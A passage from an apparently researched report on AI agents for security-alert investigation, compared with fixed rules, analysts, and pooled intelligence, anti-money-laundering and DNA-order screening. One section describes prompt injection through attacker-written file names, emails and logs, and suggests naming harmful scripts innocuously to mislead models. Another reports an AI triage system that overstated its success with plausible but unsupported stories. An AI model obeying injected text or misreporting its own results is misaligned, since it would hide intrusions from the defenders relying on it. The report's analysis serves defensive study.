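The test's main weakness is its attack alerts. All 225 came from one scenario, and two detection rules produced 220 of them. Both rules flag faulty requests to a web server, which the intruder's scanning programs sent in large numbers, and neither rule produced any of the harmless alerts in the sample. A one-line program that escalated alerts from those two rules and dismissed everything else would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have chosen those rules without knowing which alerts were attacks, and on a busy public website they would also flag harmless traffic. Even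 so, the test can't show that triage needs a language model. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that didn't come from web scanning, including one of the two in which the intruder gained administrator rights.

A second, more varied scenario included stolen passwords and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

Structure also helped in smaller experiments. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) found that four models were much more accurate with a fixed menu of searches and a separate step for the verdict than without this workflow. They tested only one hypothetical alert, with older or smaller models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

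### An investigator in a large company's SOC

*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest evidence from real operations, based on work with the SOC of an internet company that serves billions of people. The SOC already had a language model that traced alerts back to the intruder's point of entry and, by its own figures, had a high success rate. When people audited its reports in January 2026, they confirmed only 64.7%. Many of the rest were plausible stories that the logs didn't support. A SOC that trusted the tool's own figures would have closed cases without knowing how the intruder got in.

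SherAgent, the replacement, works on the data behind a provenance graph. It fills in prepared search templates, widens a search step by step if it finds nothing, and records its findings in a tree. After deployment it processed 53,849 alerts. Staff checked 980 cases, ten a day, and confirmed more than 96% of them.

Li and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model. SherAgent found the right entry point in 92.2% of cases, and the old system did so in 61.1%. The cases were harder than average, since 125 of the 175 (71%) had gaps in their logs, compared with 11.4% in production. Another 25 cases had no discoverable answer. Li and colleagues chose these because the old system had wrongly reported success on them, so they are biased against that system. In three repeated runs, the old system again reported success on 17 to 22 of them, and SherAgent did so on 2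 or 3.

This comparison included fixed methods, so it is unusually useful for choosing between a general model and a narrow program. One of these methods, DepImpact, follows the chain of cause and effect and weights the links.

| System | Right entry point found, complete logs (50 cases) | Right entry point found, gaps in the logs (125 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| DepImpact | 50 | 0 |
| Old language-model system | 37–41 | 65–74 |
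| SherAgent | 48–50 | 110–113 |

DepImpact, a fixed program, did as well as the best model when the logs were complete. The scoring favored it by counting an answer as right even if it also named wrong entry points, and by not penalizing the amount left for an analyst to read, which averaged 191 items for DepImpact and 14 for SherAgent. When the logs had gaps, DepImpact failed every time because it can't connect events if the link between them is missing.

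In one such case, a Python program contacted a malicious address. The employee's computer had downloaded an archive named Revit.zip, which contained a text file that someone renamed as a Python script and ran. The logs didn't record the script being opened, so a fixed program could trace the alert only to ordinary Windows components. SherAgent read the command lines, inferred the renaming and followed the file back to the download. A fixed program could do the same only if a programmer had anticipated renamed scripts and written a rule for them.

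Here too, how the work was organized mattered more than the model. SherAgent succeeded in 85.1% of cases with Kimi-K2.5, the weakest of four models, which was still a much higher rate than the old system reached with its best model.

In 61.8% of SherAgent's failures, the SOC had already deleted the relevant logs because it can't afford to keep so much data for long. Noise in the search results caused another 33.8%, and unsupported guesses by the model caused only 3.6%. A better model might reduce the noise problem, but the deleted logs are a coverage gap that no joining layer, whether a model or an analyst, can repair.

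### Models that raise too many alarms

GPT-4.1 dismissed alerts too easily in ALERT-BENCH, but other models have flagged too much harmless activity. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditBench, which is built from 51 scenarios of attacks and harmless activity recorded in operating system logs. It tests GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025. On the part drawn from DARPA recordings, every model detected all five attacks in the triage task, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless pieces of log (80%), while GPT-5 flagged 12 (8%).

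The task may explain part of the difference from ALERT-BENCH. Anand and colleagues gave each model a block of log lines and asked whether it contained an attack, so the model always had something it could flag as suspicious. Tsegai and colleagues made the model search, and it often found nothing. The same product could therefore raise false alarms or miss attacks, depending on whether a company gives it log lines to judge or makes it search.

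Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that four or more models raised. In 18 of them, the models relied on names. For example, they treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" and a script called "login_keys_64bit.bat" as signs of an attack, although the recordings' creators had labeled both as harmless. An analyst at the organization might recognize such names or could ask a colleague.

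Most of the false alarms, 350 across all the tasks, came from only one or two of the five models. A simple program that raised an alarm only when at least three models agreed would discard these, though it might also miss some attacks that only one or two models noticed. Smaller models often did as well as larger ones, so using them would keep the cost of such a vote down.

### Minutes for the analyst, minutes for the intruder

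Li and colleagues asked ten practitioners how long it takes to investigate a serious alert by hand. Their answers centered on 10 to 20 minutes, while SherAgent takes about three. Whether the difference matters depends on how fast intruders move.

CrowdStrike (2026) measures this as breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes this as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. Like the company's other figures, these cover only intrusions it observed.

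If an analyst opens an alert at the moment of the break-in, a 15-minute investigation would end 14 minutes before the average intruder reaches a second machine. If the analyst has to investigate two other alerts first, they would finish after 45 minutes, 16 minutes too late. A program that needs three minutes per alert would finish all three in nine minutes, or sooner if it worked on them at the same time. The best version of risk-based alerting would also be too late for the average intruder, because it has to wait half an hour for later events.

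Two things limit this advantage. First, many break-ins raise no alert when they happen, so analysts and models both often start investigating late. At the research center, the first alert came only when the intruder began scanning other computers. Second, an investigation doesn't stop the intruder. AIDA's 13 seconds would leave 14 seconds to act against the fastest intruder on record, which is useful only if a program may lock the account or disconnect the machine without human approval. The trials measured verdicts and reports, and none gave a model that authority.

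### What practitioners object to

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. They rated over-reliance as the most serious risk, above invented facts and data leaks. Earlier studies of SOCs had mainly recorded complaints about false alarms, but these practitioners feared that a tired analyst would approve a model's decision to dismiss a real attack. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Bono's results with planted errors suggest that this fear is justified.

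Most of them therefore wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. But they know well that a model that escalates too much recreates the queue it was supposed to shorten. This approach also depends on people checking properly, and several participants admitted that they don't always verify a model's output.

The other common objection was that the models lacked local knowledge. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backup as data theft, because a large encrypted transfer at night looks like theft. About half of the participants blamed their own organizations for such errors, because the SOC couldn't give the model the right data. One engineer said the hard part is giving a model access to data from the many products customers buy, which don't work well together. A general-purpose model evidently still needs the integration work that a fixed program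 requires.

Managers also asked whether the analyst, the vendor or the security chief would be responsible for a mistake. Some participants expected analysts to lose skills they no longer practice, which would weaken the human check over time.

Not all participants were cautious. One analyst thought a delay does more harm than an error, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. One company with more than 150,000 employees already used a model to handle alerts about a single account logging in from two distant places. The sample excluded people who had never used language models in their work, and most participants came from Western Europe. Participants reported opinions, a few of which were about models that have since improved.

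### Attackers who write to the model

A language model reads the text its tools return, and an attacker can write some of that text, including emails, file names and commands recorded in logs. The attacker may include false explanations, or instructions to the model, which is known as prompt injection. This weakness is specific to models that read free text. A fixed program that counts alerts, for example, doesn't follow instructions in a file name.

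Li and colleagues acknowledge the risk for SherAgent. They suggest removing parts of a command that have no function and checking each log entry against the rest of the reconstructed attack, but they didn't test either defense against an attacker trying to mislead the system. Anand and colleagues also left out attacks designed to evade language models, but their finding about names suggests an easy way to do so. If a model rates a harmless script as more suspicious because of its name, an intruder has a reason to give a harmful script an ordinary name.

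CrowdStrike reports that attackers injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025. That figure covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how often attackers have deceived alert-handling systems. Thurner and colleagues had left prompt injection off their list of risks, but many participants raised it. One said that no reliable defense exists yet. A member of a red team, which attacks its own organization to test it, had found an AI assistant so badly configured that it revealed every employee's salary.

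The damage depends largely on what the model is allowed to do. The university's agent can only read records, through a fixed set of functions, and Banstola and colleagues argue that a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation at worst. That is true of accidental errors that an analyst notices. But if an intruder steers the agent towards a reassuring report and the analyst copies it into the ticket, the result is a missed attack. The potential damage is greater still if the model can also lock accounts.

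Some of these weaknesses are older than language models. Many exceptions in the public Sigma rules also let an intruder avoid detection by using a particular file name, and deceptive emails mislead people. A model and a fixed rule that check the same alert separately would be harder to fool than either alone, as long as the model can't override the rule.

### Systems tested and comparisons made

| Study | AI system | Compared with analysts working alone? | Compared with a fixed program? | Records involved |
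|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Microsoft's phishing agent | Yes | No | Reported emails |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Dropzone AI's agent | Yes | No | Cloud storage and logins, in separate cases |
| Banstola and colleagues | An agent on a locally run model | Only with estimated times | No | Network alerts, address logs, device register |
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and five open-weight models | No | No | Server and network logs |
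| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.5 | Only with estimated times | Yes | Programs, files and connections on company machines |
| Anand and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 4 | No | No | Operating system logs |

Most of the main results come from models released in 2025, and eSentire's analysts used the older GPT-4. Models from late 2026 may well make fewer errors of judgment. But they would still lack the deleted logs, and a stronger model could still draw the wrong conclusion from an empty search if its instructions allow it.

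None of these studies staged an attack that ran from email through a login and a laptop into cloud storage, then gave analysts, a fixed program such as risk-based alerting, and a language model the same records and the same amount of time. Li and colleagues came closest with their fixed methods, but they followed attacks through machine logs that one company had already put into a common format. They did not test the hardest part of the running example, which is matching an email recipient to a login, a laptop and a storage account across four vendors' records.

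## Intelligence, money laundering and DNA orders: other fields that joined separate watchers

Other fields also divide surveillance among specialists. Intelligence agencies split the search for terrorists, each bank monitors its own customers for money laundering, and companies that make DNA to order each check their own buyers. Reformers have linked the intelligence agencies, researchers have simulated linking the banks' monitoring, and linking the DNA companies' checks has only been proposed. None of this is a controlled experiment, but the intelligence reforms have faced real opponents for two decades, and the money-laundering tests compared separate and linked monitoring on the same data.

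### One plot and two agencies

In 2001 the CIA was watching for attacks on American targets overseas, and the FBI was waiting for evidence of terrorists already settled in the United States. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, says the September 11 plot "fell into the void between the foreign and domestic threats". Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it, which would be called a coverage gap in security tools.

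The agencies also had a correlation gap, because they held different facts about two of the future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. The CIA knew by early 2000 that Mihdhar had an American visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't tell the FBI. On 11 June 2001, analysts from both agencies met FBI agents in New York and showed them surveillance photographs that included Mihdhar. The CIA analyst knew about the visa and the flight, but nobody asked him and he didn't mention them. The FBI analyst had reports of intercepted messages linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but she didn't share them because they carried a warning against giving them to criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. Mihdhar got a new visa two days after the meeting.

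One person eventually joined the records, but the response was then slow. An FBI analyst on loan to the CIA began rereading the old cables in her free time on 24 July, and by 21 August she had found the one about Los Angeles. The next day, the immigration service told her that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. The FBI then sent its New York office a request to find him, dated 28 August. It was marked "routine", which allowed 30 days for a reply, until 27 September.

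Most of the missing steps were simple lookups. The 9/11 Commission's chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) describes how the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had the first names "Nawaf" and "Khalid" in late 1999. The agency could quickly have found Hazmi's full name in its own database, and the State Department could then have found his visa. But the agency saw its job as answering requests, and nobody made one. The chapter compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

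Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, later said that most of its members thought better joining of intelligence would have stopped the attacks. In the chapter itself, the Commission was more cautious. It doubted that putting the two men on a watchlist would have been enough, because al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country, and neither man was a pilot. Following them after they arrived might have revealed more of the plot, if the FBI had been patient and hadn't lost track of them.

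### A center built to connect the reports

The main remedy was a new group of people to combine what the agencies collected. Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) in 2004 to analyze all the government's intelligence on terrorism, except what was purely domestic. It also created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), the center could assign responsibilities to other agencies but could not direct their operations.

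On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. The device caught fire but did not explode. Five weeks earlier, his father had told American embassy officers in Nigeria that extremists might be influencing his son, who planned to travel to Yemen. Other reports described an al Qaeda branch in Yemen that intended to attack the United States, and some contained fragments about a man who was probably Abdulmutallab.

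The White House (2010) review found that analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC could have obtained all of this. It described the problem as a failure to "connect the dots" rather than a lack of information sharing, and contrasted it with the barriers to sharing that existed before 2001. The fragments were mixed in with a large number of other reports, and the agencies' software did little to help analysts link them. No part of the government had taken responsibility for following the threat to its conclusion.

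Anyone who maintains a SIEM would recognize two of the failures. First, a misspelling of Abdulmutallab's name led the State Department to believe that he had no valid visa. A fixed program that tolerated small differences in spelling would probably have found the visa. Second, the embassy's report alone did not meet the threshold for putting him on a watchlist, and the staff who judged it did not add the other evidence available in their databases.

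The government had given the CIA and the NCTC overlapping duties so that one could catch what the other missed. Both missed the plot, partly because analysts at both were focused on threats to Americans in Yemen, so their misses were not independent.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) partly disagrees with the White House about access. Four of its 14 points of failure concern reports that did not reach the people who needed them, so some barriers remained in 2009. For example, the CIA sent out some key reporting only after the attack, and an FBI analyst couldn't open relevant reports because her computer profile was set up incorrectly. But the committee also found that the NCTC had the responsibility and the capability to make the connection, and that its analysts had no instructions to track every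 threat to the United States from the Yemeni group.

The case is strong evidence that giving capable people access to records is not enough, but it shows less about how often the new system fails, since analysts had thousands of other reports to consider and the public knows little about the plots they stopped. The White House review credited the same analysts and structure with many earlier successes and concluded that the agencies didn't need another reorganization.

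### Twenty years of results that are hard to grade

The reforms moved some boundaries but didn't remove them. In November 2009 an army officer, Nidal Hasan, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had been in contact with a known terrorist in Yemen, but not all the agencies knew that. In 2012 the government responded to both 2009 attacks with guidelines that let the NCTC obtain and keep more data from other federal databases. The center still can't act against purely domestic terrorism. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress in May 2026 that this restriction was a dangerous anachronism.

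The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence considers the NCTC effective and thinks better sharing has helped catch people in the United States who were openly in touch with foreign terrorist groups. It adds that many successes stay secret. That is plausible, but it means outsiders can't compare the rate of missed plots before and after 2004. Hoffman, in *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, warns against treating the absence of another catastrophic attack as proof that the security system works, and questions whether the original failure was mainly one of intelligence.

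Joining separate watchers also has running costs. The Director's office was supposed to have several hundred staff but grew far larger, and in August 2025 the Director announced large cuts. Witnesses told the committee that the office should be smaller and concentrate on integration. The committee noted concerns that the cuts might also damage integration. The Washington Times (2026) reports a broader warning from the same hearing that the defenses built after 2001 were eroding.

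### What each bank can see

Criminals launder money by moving it through many accounts until its origin is hard to trace. If the accounts are at five banks, each bank sees only the payments into and out of its own accounts, and those payments may look ordinary. Pooling the banks' records can reveal the chain, for the same reason that a program with both series of coin tosses can find a pattern that neither detector can.

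*Project Aurora* (2023), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, measured the difference that combining payment data makes in detecting money laundering. Because real payment data are confidential, the project team simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses using 29 financial institutions in six countries. The team planted laundering schemes in the data, then tried to find them with fixed rules and four kinds of machine learning. It ran each method separately on data from one institution, one country, and all six countries.

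The most successful method was a graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of who pays whom. The team also tested pooling with privacy protections, in which banks encrypt customers' identities and add random noise to payment details.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives, compared with fixed rules in single banks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, each bank alone | Up to 25% | – |
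| Machine learning, each bank alone | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| Graph network, all six countries pooled | About 80% | More than 75% |
| Pooled within each country, with privacy protections | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Pooled across all six countries, with privacy protections | About 75% | About 80% |
| Banks train a shared model but keep their payments | Slightly under 70% | About 40% |

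BIS summarizes the result as up to three times as much laundering detected. That figure compares pooled machine learning with fixed rules in separate banks. Roughly half the gain came from better methods inside each bank, which require no sharing. The rest, still a large gain, came from pooling.

Narrow AI did the joining in these tests. The graph network classifies accounts from features such as how fast money moves on and how close each payment is to a reporting limit. It can't read a customer's letter or explain a business trip.

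Three assumptions made its task easier. Every bank used the same data fields, no data were missing, and the launderers' methods stayed the same between training and testing. The first two remove interpretation and coverage gaps, and the third removes the opponent who adapts. The team also chose planted schemes that spread over many accounts because these suited the demonstration.

### A smaller gain from a fairer comparison

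*Project Hertha* (BIS and the Bank of England, June 2025) used a stronger baseline. Its simulated data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million payments over a year. The data included 2,000 planted schemes of ten types, and about 1% of accounts were illicit. The project gave the banks and the payment system operator the same kind of machine learning. The banks had full data on their own customers, while the operator saw payments between all the banks but only a few facts about each payment. In every arrangement, the models flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

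| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The broad view alone was slightly worse than the narrow ones, because the operator knew little about each customer. With both views combined, the banks found about 12% more illicit accounts than they found alone. In a country with 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of them illicit, the banks would catch 490 instead of 440 and wrongly flag 510 customers instead of 560. BIS calls the improvement "material, but small".

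The benefit varied widely around the average. Joining doubled detection accuracy for some schemes that run through many accounts at different banks. It helped much less with schemes that involve few accounts or rely partly on cash, which the payment system doesn't record. This fits the finding from computer logs that linking signals helps only with attacks that leave traces in several places.

A bank gained less by taking the higher of its own score and the payment system's than by having its model use past cases to learn when the payment system's score was reliable. That learning needs confirmed examples. Programs that only searched for unusual accounts in the payment data found 6% of the illicit ones, and more than nine in ten of the accounts they flagged were innocent. Programs trained on known cases found 39% of the illicit accounts.

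Of these projects, Hertha's test on new schemes comes closest to including an adaptive opponent. Joining helped more there, with a relative gain of 26%, but the combined system still found only 41% of the accounts, compared with 57% for familiar schemes. A newer type of model that learns directly from sequences of payments did better on the unfamiliar schemes, though it is still a narrow system. The criminals in the simulation didn't know that anyone was pooling the data, and real ones might switch to cash or to payment systems outside the pool.

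Both projects are still some way from ordinary use. BIS began a second phase of Aurora in 2025 that aims to run tests with real institutions, and the Central Bank of Chile has become a partner in Hertha. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks, was still preparing simulated data in 2026 for firms to test their tools on, according to *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* by Gosland, Mueller and colleagues.

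### DNA orders that nobody sees together

Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Because a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, many suppliers check both the order and the customer. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has a common screening protocol for its members, but membership is voluntary. Each company checks its own orders and doesn't see what the customer has bought elsewhere.

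Biosecurity specialists have proposed several ways to share records, some more revealing than others. Suppliers could share only the names of customers they have refused, much as banks might share a warning about an account. They could rely on a common service that verifies each customer once, or a trusted body could hold a protected record of all orders and look for worrying combinations. Only the last would close the correlation gap, but it is the most intrusive. Some screening services already offer a shared list of dangerous sequences, which makes companies' checks more consistent but doesn't link a customer's orders across suppliers.

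As far as is publicly known, nobody kept an industry-wide record of DNA orders in 2026. Even screening by individual suppliers was on uncertain footing in the United States. A 2024 federal policy told researchers with government funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders, but an executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it. The National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which coordinated intelligence on foreign biological threats, also lost its standalone role in the cuts of August 2025. The center was one place where warnings from different agencies could be combined, though it did not screen orders. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that the center might have been redundant but called the danger of biological threats "terrifying and enduring".

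No one has yet joined the separate watchers of DNA orders, so there is no before-and-after result. Hertha's results suggest that using machine learning to join them would be difficult. Confirmed attempts to buy DNA for an attack are extremely rare, so a system would have almost no examples to learn from, and one that flagged unusual orders would mostly flag unusual research. A practical system for joining the watchers would probably combine fixed rules with a biologist who can phone the customer.

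### Why known methods go unused

The law is the most obvious obstacle. BIS lists bank secrecy, data protection, competition law and the risk of defamation suits. Many countries also forbid "tipping off", revealing that a bank has reported a customer to the authorities. Warning another bank could break that rule. A law may permit one form of cooperation but not another, so a system designed for one country can be illegal in a neighboring one.

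Uncertainty about the law can stop people from sharing information, just as a prohibition would. The 9/11 Commission concluded that some failures to share information before the attacks resulted from legal misunderstandings. An analyst who is unsure whether a colleague may see a report risks a reprimand by sharing it, but usually foresees no risk to herself in withholding it.

Privacy rules also prevent harm. Almost everyone in a pool of payment records is innocent, and a false match can lead a bank to close someone's account. A pool of DNA orders would reveal unpublished research and trade secrets to whoever ran it. The 2012 guidelines that gave the NCTC more data raised a similar concern about ordinary Americans, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence says it is still an open question whether the balance is right.

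Technical protections can reduce the conflict, but they can also weaken detection. In Aurora, privacy protections lowered the share of launderers found from about 80% to 75%. The team had first tried to encrypt everything in a form that computers can analyze without decrypting, but gave up because the encrypted data were too large. BIS also warns that encrypted records may still count as personal data, and that a central pool would be a "honeypot" for organized criminals and hostile states. The shared store in a SOC is also an attractive target for attackers.

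Someone also has to pay for pooling. Banks already spend more than $200 billion a year complying with rules against financial crime, and the benefit of pooling goes largely to society and to other banks. A DNA supplier that adds checks bears the expense and may lose customers to one that doesn't. In both fields, participants who join early gain little because the pool's value depends on how many members it has.

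### How closely each field resembles a security team

| | Terrorism intelligence | Money laundering | DNA orders | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins the records | Analysts | Narrow programs, in simulations | Nobody | Fixed rules and analysts |
| Is there a common key? | Names, often misspelled | Account numbers | Customer names and addresses | Often none across vendors |
| Confirmed cases to learn from | Few, mostly secret | Many, but most crimes go undetected | Almost none | Some, very unevenly spread |
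| Time to act | Weeks or months | Minutes to days | Days, before the order ships | Often minutes |
| Does the opponent adapt? | Yes | Yes, but hardly in the simulations | Presumably | Yes |

Of these fields, terrorism intelligence faces the opponent most like a computer intruder. Al Qaeda replaced people who couldn't get into the country, much as an intruder tries another account when one is locked. But analysts in 2009 had five weeks between the father's warning and the flight, while a security team often has less than half an hour. The analysts failed to join the information by hand in those five weeks, so their process is a poor model for decisions that must be made in minutes.

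Of these fields, money laundering has the data most like security's, with huge volumes, rare crimes and many false positives. Its main advantage over security is the account number, which identifies the same account to every bank in a payment. Without such a shared identifier, a security team could gain less than Hertha's banks did, but it might gain more because each of its tools holds less information about a user than a bank holds about a customer.

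DNA suppliers can hold an order for a day while someone checks it, with little harm to an honest customer. Most security teams lack this option, because holding every unfamiliar login for a day would stop a company from working.

The legal barriers differ most. One company usually owns its email, login, endpoint and cloud records, so it can put them in one store without asking competitors or changing bank secrecy laws, although employee privacy rules may limit what it collects. The barriers return when an intruder uses one supplier to reach many customers, as in the SolarWinds campaign, because each victim holds only its own logs, just as a single bank holds only its own transaction records.
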